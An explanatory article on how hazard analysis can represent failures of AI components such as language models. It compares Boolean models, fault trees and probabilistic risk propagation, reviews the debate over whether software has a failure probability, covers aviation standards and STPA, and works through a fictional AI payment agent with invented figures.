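# Binary and probabilistic representations of AI failure in system hazard analysis

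## Hazard analysis and the AI component

Before a system goes into use, engineers carry out a hazard analysis to work out how it could cause harm. The older techniques suit machines whose parts either work or break. Many systems now contain an AI component, often a large language model (a program that generates text or instructions for other software). Such a component usually gives right answers but sometimes gives wrong ones. Engineers can represent these failures in three main ways. They can record only that the component may fail, give the failure a probability and enter it in a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine), or describe it with probability distributions and pass those through a model of the system. The choice determines which questions the analysis can answer, such as whether one failure alone is enough to cause harm or how often harm will occur in a year.

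*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps, the third of which is hazard analysis. By then, engineers have described the system's environment and what the system must do. They consider the two together to find circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command, and turn their findings into safety requirements. They repeat the analysis as the design changes, because a safeguard can introduce new hazards. For example, fire suppression equipment added to an electronics bay can itself fail. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to the early steps, where engineers set and validate requirements, and none to the later checking of the finished implementation.

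Hazard analysis produces a record of each hazard. The US Department of Defense's safety standard, *System Safety* (2012), prescribes a tracking system that holds, for each hazard, the mishaps it could lead to, successive assessments of its risk, the countermeasures considered and chosen, the evidence that they work, and the formal acceptance of any remaining risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the application of hazard analysis techniques to the most capable general-purpose AI as comparatively limited.

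### Losses, hazards and failures

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent, a language model that can operate other software, reads an invoice and proposes a payment. A second model call (one request to an AI model and its response) checks the proposal. A fixed rule, written in ordinary code with no AI, then compares the payee with the company's record of approved payees. If the payment passes both checks, it goes out.

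*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss roughly as damage to something that the system's stakeholders value, and its examples range from loss of human life to damaged reputation and leaked information. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for identifying unsafe control actions without assigning probabilities. Here the loss is the company's money. Not every standard addresses this kind of loss. The Department of Defense grades monetary loss, with anything under $100,000 in the lowest of four categories, but the costs it lists are for repair, cleanup, injury and fines.

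A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. In the payment system, the hazard is that the system sends a wrong payment, meaning one whose payee or amount differs from what the company owes. An honest recipient may return the money, but the payment is still a hazard under Leveson and Thomas's definition, which requires only that a loss would follow in some worst-case environment. They also draw the system's boundary around what its designers can control, which here includes the payments the company sends but not the recipient's actions.

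They also warn against including a component's malfunction in the hazard. "The model misreads an invoice" is a cause, and an analyst who records it as the hazard will overlook cases where the model reads the invoice correctly but the system still sends the wrong payment. A properly stated hazard can be turned directly into design constraints. In this example, the system must send only payments that match what the company owes, and if it sends one that doesn't, someone must detect it and try to recover the money.

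A failure, by contrast, is an output or action of a component that violates what the system requires of that component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish a failure from the fault that causes it and from the error, which is the incorrect internal state that a fault produces and that other parts may still catch and correct. A wrong proposal from the agent is a failure, and it leads to the hazard only if the checker and the rule both let it through.

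Hazards can also arise when no component fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements omitted it. The software therefore registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that many of the worst recent disasters came from interactions of this sort, but they concentrate on component failures because they judge AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of such failures.

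Safeguards are measures that remove a hazard or reduce its risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of standards, ranks them: first a design that avoids the hazard, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The checker and the payee rule are both guards. Bloomfield and Rushby rely most on guards that engineers can understand completely, like the payee rule, because a system with such guards requires only much weaker assumptions about its AI.

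Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. According to the ISO/IEC guide, every product has some, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act, in the text given by the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the residual risk of high-risk AI systems to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, and calls for tests against probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. An analysis that records only that a component "may fail" therefore lacks the probability that is part of the definition of risk.

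### The payment system in numbers

The agent makes 1,000,000 payments a year. Four events matter. Their probabilities are fictional, picked to make the arithmetic easy.

| Event | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent proposes a wrong payment | 0.001 per payment |
| B | The checker passes the wrong payment | 0.05, measured on planted errors |
| C | The payee rule fails to block the wrong payment | 0.1 |
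| D | The payee record itself is wrong | 0.000001 per payment |

Event A comes to about 1,000 wrong proposals a year. The figure for B, one in twenty, comes from a test in which staff slip known errors into the checker's work and count how many the checker passes. The test doesn't measure whether the agent's own mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. The rule in C stops any payment to an account outside the record, so it misses a wrong amount sent to the right supplier and a payment to the wrong supplier if that supplier is also in the record.

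Event D is an error in the supplier's account number, which somebody has mistyped or a thief has altered. Even if the agent and the checker both work properly, the rule will approve the payment because it relies on the incorrect record. A wrong payment therefore goes out when A, B and C all occur, or when D occurs alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take "rarely" to mean about one in a million in a system that needs assurance, but at a million payments a year, that is still roughly one wrong payment a year.

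### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Decoding software then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and the next step begins from the longer text. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

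p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the token with the highest score.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1, so the agent would deny the same request from the same customer about once in fifty runs. The probability of denial falls to about 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at temperature 2. A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which tool the software calls and every step that follows.

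An operator can turn off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on one large open model. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

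He traces the variation to rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. A tiny shift in the scores can swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, after which the texts diverge. With software that fixes the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test workload.

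The effect has persisted. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one fixed prompt run in five batch settings with sampling off. In one setting, the output changed from the 58th token on, which shows that the effect can occur but not how often. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives rates for two small, now old models. Repeated requests at temperature zero produced differing outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b. The effect of numerical noise also seems to depend on token probability. With sampling on, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the noise significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. An account number that the model reproduces with near certainty should therefore be fairly safe from it.

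This variation is a failure only where the system requires something specific. Both of the Feynman answers are true, because Queens is in New York City. A payment system can work however the agent phrases its reasons, but it needs the correct account number.

For a hazard analysis, then, chance enters at two points. One is the input that arrives: which invoice comes in, with what layout, and which records the surrounding software adds before the model sees it. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use its operational profile. The other is the sampling of the output once the input is fixed, and the server's rounding effects belong here too, since they can change the answer to an unchanged request. Let q(x) be the share of the year's invoices that are of type x, and f(x) the chance that the agent gets an invoice of that type wrong. The agent's failure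 probability is then

P(A) = Σ_x q(x) f(x)

In the payment system this sum is 0.001, and different kinds of agent could produce it. One agent might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any invoice wrong, whatever its type. Another might handle 999 invoices in 1,000 perfectly and misread the remaining one every time, say because it is a credit note laid out like a bill. Engineers call this a systematic failure, one that recurs whenever its conditions recur. Over a year the two agents make about the same number of wrong proposals. But if the company runs each doubtful invoice through the agent again, this will almost always correct the first agent's errors and never the second's.

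If sampling is off and the arithmetic is fixed, every f(x) is either 0 or 1, but the failure probability remains because chance still determines which invoices arrive. The probability can also change without any change to the model. If the company takes on a supplier that sends many credit notes, q(x) shifts and P(A) rises.

### Three ways to write the failure down

A Boolean hazard model treats each failure as either possible or not, without assigning it a probability. For the payment system, it would state that the agent may propose a wrong payment, the checker may pass it, the rule may fail to block it, and the record may be wrong. The analyst then works out which combinations are enough to send a wrong payment. This shows, without any measurement, that event D is enough on its own. STPA also does without probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object to them on principle, arguing that a probability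 presupposes a chance event and that failures of software and human beings are not chance events. However, a language model with sampling switched on produces its output partly at random, so the objection needs a further argument before it covers this case.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" gates to the individual failures that could cause it. Its structure can represent the same information as the Boolean model. Once each individual failure has a probability, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the unwanted event, and so estimate how many wrong payments to expect in a year. This calculation requires a single figure for each failure, including the agent's, and an assumption about whether the failures occur independently.

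Probabilistic risk propagation replaces the single figures with distributions and specifies how the parts depend on one another. The 0.05 for the checker is based on a limited number of planted errors, so the true value might be 0.03 or 0.08. An analyst who carries that uncertainty through the model gets a probability distribution of yearly totals. The analyst can also model dependence, for example with a Bayesian network, a graph that links each uncertain quantity to its direct causes. In the invoice system, a smudged invoice can raise both the chance that the agent misreads it and the chance that the checker does. This method requires more inputs than a fault tree with single figures, and each distribution and link needs supporting evidence.

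## Does an AI component have a failure probability?

Both numerical methods depend on a failure probability for the AI component, but engineers were arguing about whether software can have one long before language models existed. Some hold that a program is either right or wrong, so a failure rate for it is meaningless. Others hold that the rate is a real quantity that measures how often the program meets inputs it handles wrongly.

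### Random and systematic failures

In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), Schäbe quotes the definitions of random hardware failure and systematic failure from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random point in time" and results from degradation, such as wear. A systematic failure is "deterministically associated with a certain cause", and only a change to the design, process, documentation or a similar factor will eliminate it.

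In the payment system, a server disk wearing out is a random failure, and replacing the disk fixes it. If a programmer wrote the payee rule to compare only the first eight digits of an account number, the rule will approve any account that shares those digits with an approved one. This is a systematic failure, and it will remain if the same program is installed on a new disk.

The word "systematic" describes the cause of a failure, not its timing. The faulty rule does no harm until a payment arrives for an account that differs only in the later digits, and nobody knows when that will happen. Schäbe argues that design errors in general cause failures at random times because the influences that trigger them arrive at random. The definitions therefore don't settle whether a systematic failure can have a probability, and standards differ on this. Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing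 for software, but the aviation industry decided against it.

### Why aviation fault trees omit software errors

Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA. It sets software levels based on the consequences of a failure, with more rigorous development required for worse consequences. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features of the development process, such as the rate at which developers find defects. Its stated reason is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

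Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation engineers derive two separate requirements from the severity of a hazard, a ceiling on its probability and a level of rigour in development. For a minor hazard, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the ceiling is one in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide the probability ceiling among the hardware parts but assign software only a level of rigour.

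In a 2024 exchange on a system safety mailing list, one engineer said that guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration assigns software a failure rate of zero because nobody can estimate the true rate reliably. Software errors then add nothing to the total failure probability in a fault tree. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, replied that assigning a rate of zero might be an acceptable way to show compliance, but that the regulation itself makes no exception for software.

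The zero is a bookkeeping convention, and nobody in the exchange took it as a measurement. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes European practice similarly in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Engineers treat development errors as a possible shared cause of several failures and address them through the system's architecture and a separate analysis. Their probability calculation covers the hardware and the reliability of the input data. If the payment company gave all its software a zero, including the agent, the calculation would include only event D (the wrong payee record) and leave out the agent's 1,000 wrong proposals a year.

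### The case for "1 or 0"

Daniels and Tudor defend aviation's refusal to assign software a failure probability. They argue that statistics works for mechanical parts because engineers understand how those parts fail, through corrosion, fatigue or variation in manufacture, and that software has no such mechanisms. A reliability engineer who asks for the software's failure probability should therefore expect the answer "1" or "0", though Daniels and Tudor concede that this answer tends not to satisfy the engineer.

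Many of the models that do produce a figure treat the runs of a program as a Bernoulli process. Like repeated tosses of the same coin, each run either succeeds or fails, with the same chance of success every time. Daniels and Tudor accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the chance stays the same and conclude that these models give engineers exaggerated confidence.

The first example concerns stored state, meaning anything a program keeps from one run to the next. A program adds one to a 16-bit counter at each run. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter wraps to zero and the output is wrong. An engineer who had watched every correct run would be very confident in the program just before it failed.

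Their second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor also cite Ariane 5, a rocket that failed catastrophically after its builders reused software from Ariane 4 under slightly different flight conditions.

Three shorter examples follow:

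- Defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had none, so one defect in a component makes more defects there likely.
- Programs can contain hidden features, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, or malicious code that waits for a trigger.
- A million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance that any copy will run for two.

They allow that a fixed probability may suit some software, for example a simple safety interlock with no memory.

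### Replies to the argument

The "1 or 0" answer is correct for a single, fully specified input. Daniels and Tudor quote an earlier paper in which Ladkin and Littlewood grant that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. The uncertainty is about when they will recur. The payee rule, for example, is ordinary deterministic code, so it either always blocks a particular wrong payment or always lets it through. Event C can still have a probability of 0.1, because one wrong payment in ten is of a kind that the rule can't catch.

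Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, treats a probability as an interpretation that people place on a situation, subject to rules, rather than a property of the object itself. On this view, a program has a failure probability only once somebody specifies what counts as a trial and which operational profile the trials come from. Ladkin compares asking for the probability without these details to asking how likely a healthy man of sixty is to die while taking two steps forward. Death is nearly certain if he is standing on the parapet of a fifty-storey building, but on his own lawn the probability is about that of sudden heart failure or something similar in those few seconds.

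Ladkin agrees that the counter program doesn't behave like a coin toss, but Daniels and Tudor never say what a trial is. Ladkin defines one by a starting state, a triggering input and an outcome. If engineers reset the memory before each trial, the counter can't carry anything over from one trial to the next. If they don't, the trials depend on one another and a Bernoulli model is the wrong choice. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, add that they publicly explained how to deal with stored state as early as 1997, in guidelines for the European Space Agency.

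Defining a trial for the payment agent takes the same care. If every invoice starts a fresh model call with the same instructions, one invoice is a reasonable trial. If the agent keeps notes between invoices, a wrong account number for a supplier in those notes can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. A trial would then have to be longer, perhaps a month's work starting from empty notes.

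Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-day case a textbook mistake. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, its test sample has to cover the dates on which it will run. Ladkin doubts that anyone could have reached high confidence, since every future date is an input the program has never received. The usual remedy, he notes, is to separate the date-dependent part of the program, analyse it without running it, and test the rest statistically, but the separation doesn't always succeed.

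These replies depend on engineers knowing what the inputs are, and Ladkin recounts a case where they didn't. Experimenters in the North Sea jammed GPS signals to see how it would affect a ship, and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component inside it took its timing from GPS signals. Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems must know exactly what goes into them. This is harder for developers using a language model, whose input is whatever text reaches it, including a supplier's remarks at the foot of an invoice. Daniels and Tudor's worry about the environment therefore still largely applies to language models.

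The shorter examples are weaker. Clustering describes where defects are in the code, but the failure probability depends on how often inputs reach them, and Daniels and Tudor draw nearly the same distinction later in their paper. Ladkin would treat a hidden feature like any other cause of failure if its trigger occurs by chance, though he concedes that other triggers make modelling difficult. He sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. That is right if every trial starts from a reset, but it doesn't apply to a program that runs for months without one.

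Some real systems fit the Bernoulli model well. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may go a year between demands, so the outcome of one demand should not affect the next. At the British reactor Sizewell B, the software-based primary protection system was allowed to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, and it had other protections as backup. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate with high confidence that the system met this limit.

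Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on rigorous development and on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, developed a tool for such proofs. They cite nearly 30 years of airline service in which nobody has attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to DO-178 software failing to implement its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

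Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive but point out that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. To apply it to the next aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that past aircraft met their reliability targets and that the standard was the reason. They could then estimate how likely the next aircraft is to meet its targets.

The two sides agree that no practical amount of testing can establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours before a system enters service. They disagree about less demanding rates, where the case for probabilities is stronger. It is stronger still for the payment agent, because the alternative, proving the model correct, is mostly unavailable. Such a proof would need a formal specification of what it means to read any invoice correctly, and nobody has one.

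### When the conditions of use change

Engineers often measure a failure probability in one setting and use it in another. Schäbe sets two conditions for this. The first is that nothing in the new setting makes probability inapplicable. If high voltage from a railway's power supply reaches equipment that can't withstand it, the equipment fails at once, whatever the laboratory statistics were. He puts hacker attacks in the same class. The second is that nothing in the new setting changes the probability itself. A mechanical part under a heavier load still has a failure probability, but a different one.

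Schäbe restricts his paper to hardware, but both conditions are useful for the payment system. Event D combines typing mistakes in the payee record with deliberate changes by a thief. Typing mistakes may well occur at a steady rate, but a thief picks the moment and the supplier, and may try another route after the company responds. Past frequencies are little help in predicting what a thief will do, so it is safer to use the 0.000001 for typing mistakes alone. A shift in the mix of invoices is a change of Schäbe's second kind, and the company can measure the new probability.

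Schäbe's further claim that nobody knows how to describe systematic failures with probabilistic models is too strong for software, given Sizewell B. He also allows that a probabilistic model might remain valid when random outside events trigger a design error. More usefully, he warns that no one has proved that the long lists of precautions in safety standards, such as design reviews and quality management, are enough to keep a calculated probability valid.

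### How a deterministic classifier gets a failure probability

Pai applies the reasoning about inputs to machine learning. A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic in his sense, meaning that the same input always produces the same response, right or wrong. Its errors are therefore systematic. He defines the model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, which is the sum already given for the agent, Σ_x q(x) f(x), with every f(x) either 0 or 1.

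Suppose the company uses a model to sort incoming documents into bills and credit notes. The table gives invented figures for a deterministic classifier and for a language model that samples its output.

| Document | Share of documents, q(x) | f(x), deterministic classifier | f(x), sampled language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary credit note | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
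| Credit note laid out like a bill | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bill with a torn heading | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.5 |

The deterministic classifier gets two kinds of document wrong, so its failure probability is the sum of their shares, 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. If a large supplier redesigns its credit notes, and those that look like bills rise from 0.0008 to 0.005 of all documents, replacing ordinary credit notes, the failure probability rises to 0.0052 even though the model is the same.

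A real table would have far too many rows to fill in, so engineers estimate the sum by testing the model on a sample of documents. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the sample matches the documents the model receives in use. Pai notes that nobody can calculate a model's error on unseen inputs exactly. Theoretical bounds on that error hold only with a certain probability.

### What sampling adds

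For the sampled language model, the sum is 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.0008 × 0.9 + 0.0002 × 0.5, which is again 0.001. But a single document can now have a failure probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the model reads a bill with a torn heading correctly on about half its attempts, so the failure probability for that bill is about 0.5.

A defender of "1 or 0" has a reply. Sampling software usually takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. With the document, the seed and the order of the arithmetic all fixed, the output is fixed too, and the seed can count as part of the input. This is correct, but the failure probability survives it. Let r(s) be the probability of seed s, and let e(x, s) be 1 if the model gets document x wrong with that seed and 0 otherwise. Then

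f(x) = Σ_s r(s) e(x, s)

and the failure probability is a sum over pairs of documents and seeds.

Engineers decide how the software picks its seeds, so they know r(s), and they can estimate a document's f(x) by running it 1,000 times. But they don't control which documents suppliers send. They would learn little about the year's failure probability from running ten documents 1,000 times each, because the 10,000 results would cover only ten documents.

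### Aviation's position on machine learning

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to the same mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that committee members disagreed about whether a machine-learning model has failure modes (distinct ways of failing) and failure rates, much as engineers have long disagreed about ordinary software. Pai added that EASA accepted both ideas for machine learning, which he thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

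EASA's concept paper accepts failure probabilities for AI components. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the developer should use performance metrics to estimate the probability of each failure mode conservatively. In the suggested procedure, the developer first describes the model's inputs and outputs precisely and lists its failure modes. The developer then chooses metrics, converts them into probabilities, adds a margin because the model may do worse on new data than on development data, and accounts for any later processing that catches errors. The developer also looks for input regions where errors cluster, because the error figures are averages and can hide such clusters. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further work.

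Converting a metric into a failure probability takes some care, because overall accuracy can hide the rate of a specific failure mode. Only one in 1,000 of the payment agent's proposals is wrong, so a checker that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate. It would also pass every wrong payment, so its probability for event B would be 1. The company needs to know the share of wrong payments that the checker passes. *AI Safety*, a paper written in response to EASA's request, works out how metrics relate to failure modes for classifiers that choose between two answers.

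Pai's charge of contradiction is fair in principle. If a sum over inputs gives a classifier a failure probability, the same sum gives an ordinary program one too. In practice, the two differ in what developers expect of them. Developers of ordinary aviation software trace each piece of code to a requirement and try to remove every error they find. Nobody expects a trained image classifier to be right about every image, and an assessment that put its error rate at zero would be false.

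The joint committee's draft standard combines both views. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), a slide presentation, describes a deployed model as software that "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide calls the draft's approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its error threshold. But a qualified model then still makes errors at some rate, which the system's fault tree has to include.

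The standard remains unpublished. EUROCAE once gave a target date of 31 December 2025, but by August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026. SAE's first ballot had left about 1,800 comments to work through, and a second ballot was planned for March 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting reports are due in June 2027. The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and will exclude the two highest levels of criticality. The standard will not cover reinforcement learning, which developers use in training most current language models, until a second issue.

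EASA is writing regulations in parallel. It published a general proposal in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second, applying the framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward those specific requirements. According to EASA's statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the first proposal caps how critical an AI system's function may be at first and bans continuous learning in safety-related systems. The ban also helps keep the measured failure probability valid, because a model that kept learning in service could start to fail on inputs it had handled correctly in tests.

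## Boolean hazard models

A Boolean hazard model consists only of a list of failures and a rule for which combinations of them put the system in a hazardous state. Engineers can therefore learn a good deal about a system before anyone has estimated a failure probability.

### The structure function

For any one payment, let a be 1 if event A occurs (the agent proposes a wrong payment) and 0 if it doesn't. Define b in the same way for the checker passing the wrong payment, c for the payee rule failing to block it, and d for an error in the payee record. The structure function φ turns these four values into the state of the system, which is 1 if a wrong payment goes out and 0 if not:

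φ(a, b, c, d) = 1 − (1 − abc)(1 − d)

The product abc equals 1 only if A, B and C all occur. If abc or d equals 1, its bracket is 0 and φ is 1. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and the checker misses the mistake, but the rule blocks the payment and the record is correct. Then a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, so φ = 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the money stays in the bank. Many reliability textbooks use 1 for a working part instead, which changes the formula but not the conclusions.

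This function is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes φ from 1 to 0, so an extra failure never prevents the system from failing. Real errors occasionally cancel out, for instance when the agent drops a zero from an amount and a faulty currency routine adds one, but a safety analyst would be unwise to rely on this.

### Minimal cut sets

Four variables have 16 combinations of values, and φ is 1 in nine of them. These are the eight combinations in which D is 1 and the one in which A, B and C are 1 and D is 0.

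Most of these combinations include an unnecessary failure. For example, A and D together cause a wrong payment, but D alone is enough. Removing every combination that contains a smaller sufficient one leaves {D} and {A, B, C}. These are the minimal cut sets, the combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event but would not if any failure were removed from them.

The company can already use these sets to help decide where to spend its effort. Adding a second AI checker would add a fourth event to {A, B, C} but leave {D} unchanged. To make wrong payments impossible, the company would have to rule out at least one event from each set, which means at minimum A and D, B and D, or C and D. D appears in every pair, so even a perfect agent would leave the hazard in place. The money might be better spent on phoning the supplier, on a number the company already holds, before anyone changes an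 account number. If E is the event that the call fails to expose the error, {D} becomes {D, E}.

The size of a cut set is a poor guide to how often it occurs. With the invented figures, and if the failures are independent, {A, B, C} causes more wrong payments than {D}. A shared cause can also make a set effectively smaller, because one smudged invoice may produce both A and B.

### "Has failed" and "may fail"

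So far, a 1 has meant that an event occurred for a particular payment, which suits an accident investigation. Before deployment there are no payments to investigate, so analysts usually use a 1 to mean that the event may occur.

When "may fail" is read this way, the hazard is reachable if any combination of possible events makes φ equal 1. Because φ is monotone, the analyst needs to check only the worst case, in which every possible event happens at once. If that combination is harmless, so are all the others. All four events are possible in the payment system and φ(1, 1, 1, 1) = 1, so a wrong payment is reachable.

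The result can be too pessimistic. Suppose the checker missed only payments to accounts outside the company's record, while the rule missed only payments to accounts inside it. B and C would both be possible, but never for the same payment. The worst case would still combine them, unless an analyst who knew this wrote the exclusion into the model.

Omissions are more dangerous because they make the result too optimistic. If nobody thinks to list an event, the model in effect treats it as impossible.

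### STPA on the payment agent

STPA also records what may happen rather than how often, but its unit of analysis is the control action, a command or decision that one part of a system uses to direct another. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA in four steps.

The analyst begins by defining the losses, the hazards and the system's boundary. For the payment system, the loss is the company's money and the hazard is a wrong payment. The analyst might add failing to pay a bill on time as a second hazard, because late fees also cost money.

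The next step is a diagram of who controls what. Each controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. The agent is a controller that acts on the company's bank account by proposing payments. Its process model is the information in its prompt about which invoices are unpaid, and its feedback is the bank's confirmations. A clerk who maintains the payee record is another controller.

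Thomas (2024) traces a crash like that of the Mars Polar Lander to a wrong process model, which represented the craft as on the ground when it was still in the air.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) lists the four standard categories, which the table applies to the agent.

| Category | Unsafe control action by the payment agent |
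|---|---|
| Not provided | It doesn't propose a payment that is due |
| Provided | It proposes a payment for an invoice that the company has already paid |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It proposes full payment before processing a credit note that reduces the bill |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps renewing a monthly payment after the contract has ended |

The last step is to find loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action. The agent might propose a second payment for the same invoice in at least three ways:

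- The bank's confirmation arrives late, so the prompt still lists the invoice as unpaid.
- The supplier sends the invoice by email and again by post, with different reference numbers.
- The payment software reports an error after the money has left, and the agent's instructions tell it to retry after errors.

In all three, the checker compares the proposal with the invoice and finds a match. The payee is an approved supplier, so the rule lets the payment through. The company pays twice, although every component does what its designers required. An analyst could still describe this as A, B and C occurring together, but the checker's measured miss rate of one in twenty would be irrelevant, because the checker would pass every payment of this kind.

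The scenarios lead directly to safety requirements. Ordinary code should compare each proposal with the list of payments already sent and hold any retry until the bank confirms what happened to the first attempt.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe. In the accident model behind STPA, risk therefore depends on how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, rather than on the probability and severity of failures.

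Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst. Pressure rose, and liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level. A protection system then shut the gas outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare. That trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded, although no protective device had failed before the vessels gave way.

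Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated them after its composition changed. Everyone believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so anyone asked for its probability would presumably have given a number close to zero. But an analyst with the same belief would also have left the reaction off a Boolean list, so the case shows the danger of unexamined assumptions as much as the danger of relying on probability estimates.

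An older paper, Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), focuses on why likelihood is hard to estimate. Engineers build new systems because the old ones no longer suffice, so records of the old ones are a poor guide to the new ones. People also tend to call an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a cause, and to stop looking for causes once they have found one.

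The paper compares STPA results with official risk assessments. For the Black Hawk helicopter, the official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. STPA analysts found realistic scenarios for every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. A naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment, although an STPA analysis had identified further dangers, and it collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from people applying their own method.

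A better-controlled study at a fertiliser plant compared STPA with HAZOP, a method in which a team checks a plant's design for deviations such as "no flow". The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed the need to close a gas valve during a particular shutdown, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team analysed the same plant without knowing about the fire, and the researchers concluded that HAZOP had left important gaps. But HAZOP doesn't need probabilities either, so the result is better evidence about how STPA searches for hazards than about whether to use numbers.

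In its slides, AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, notes that combining component reliabilities into one system figure assumes that losses come from random, independent component failures, and questions whether software or people behave that way.

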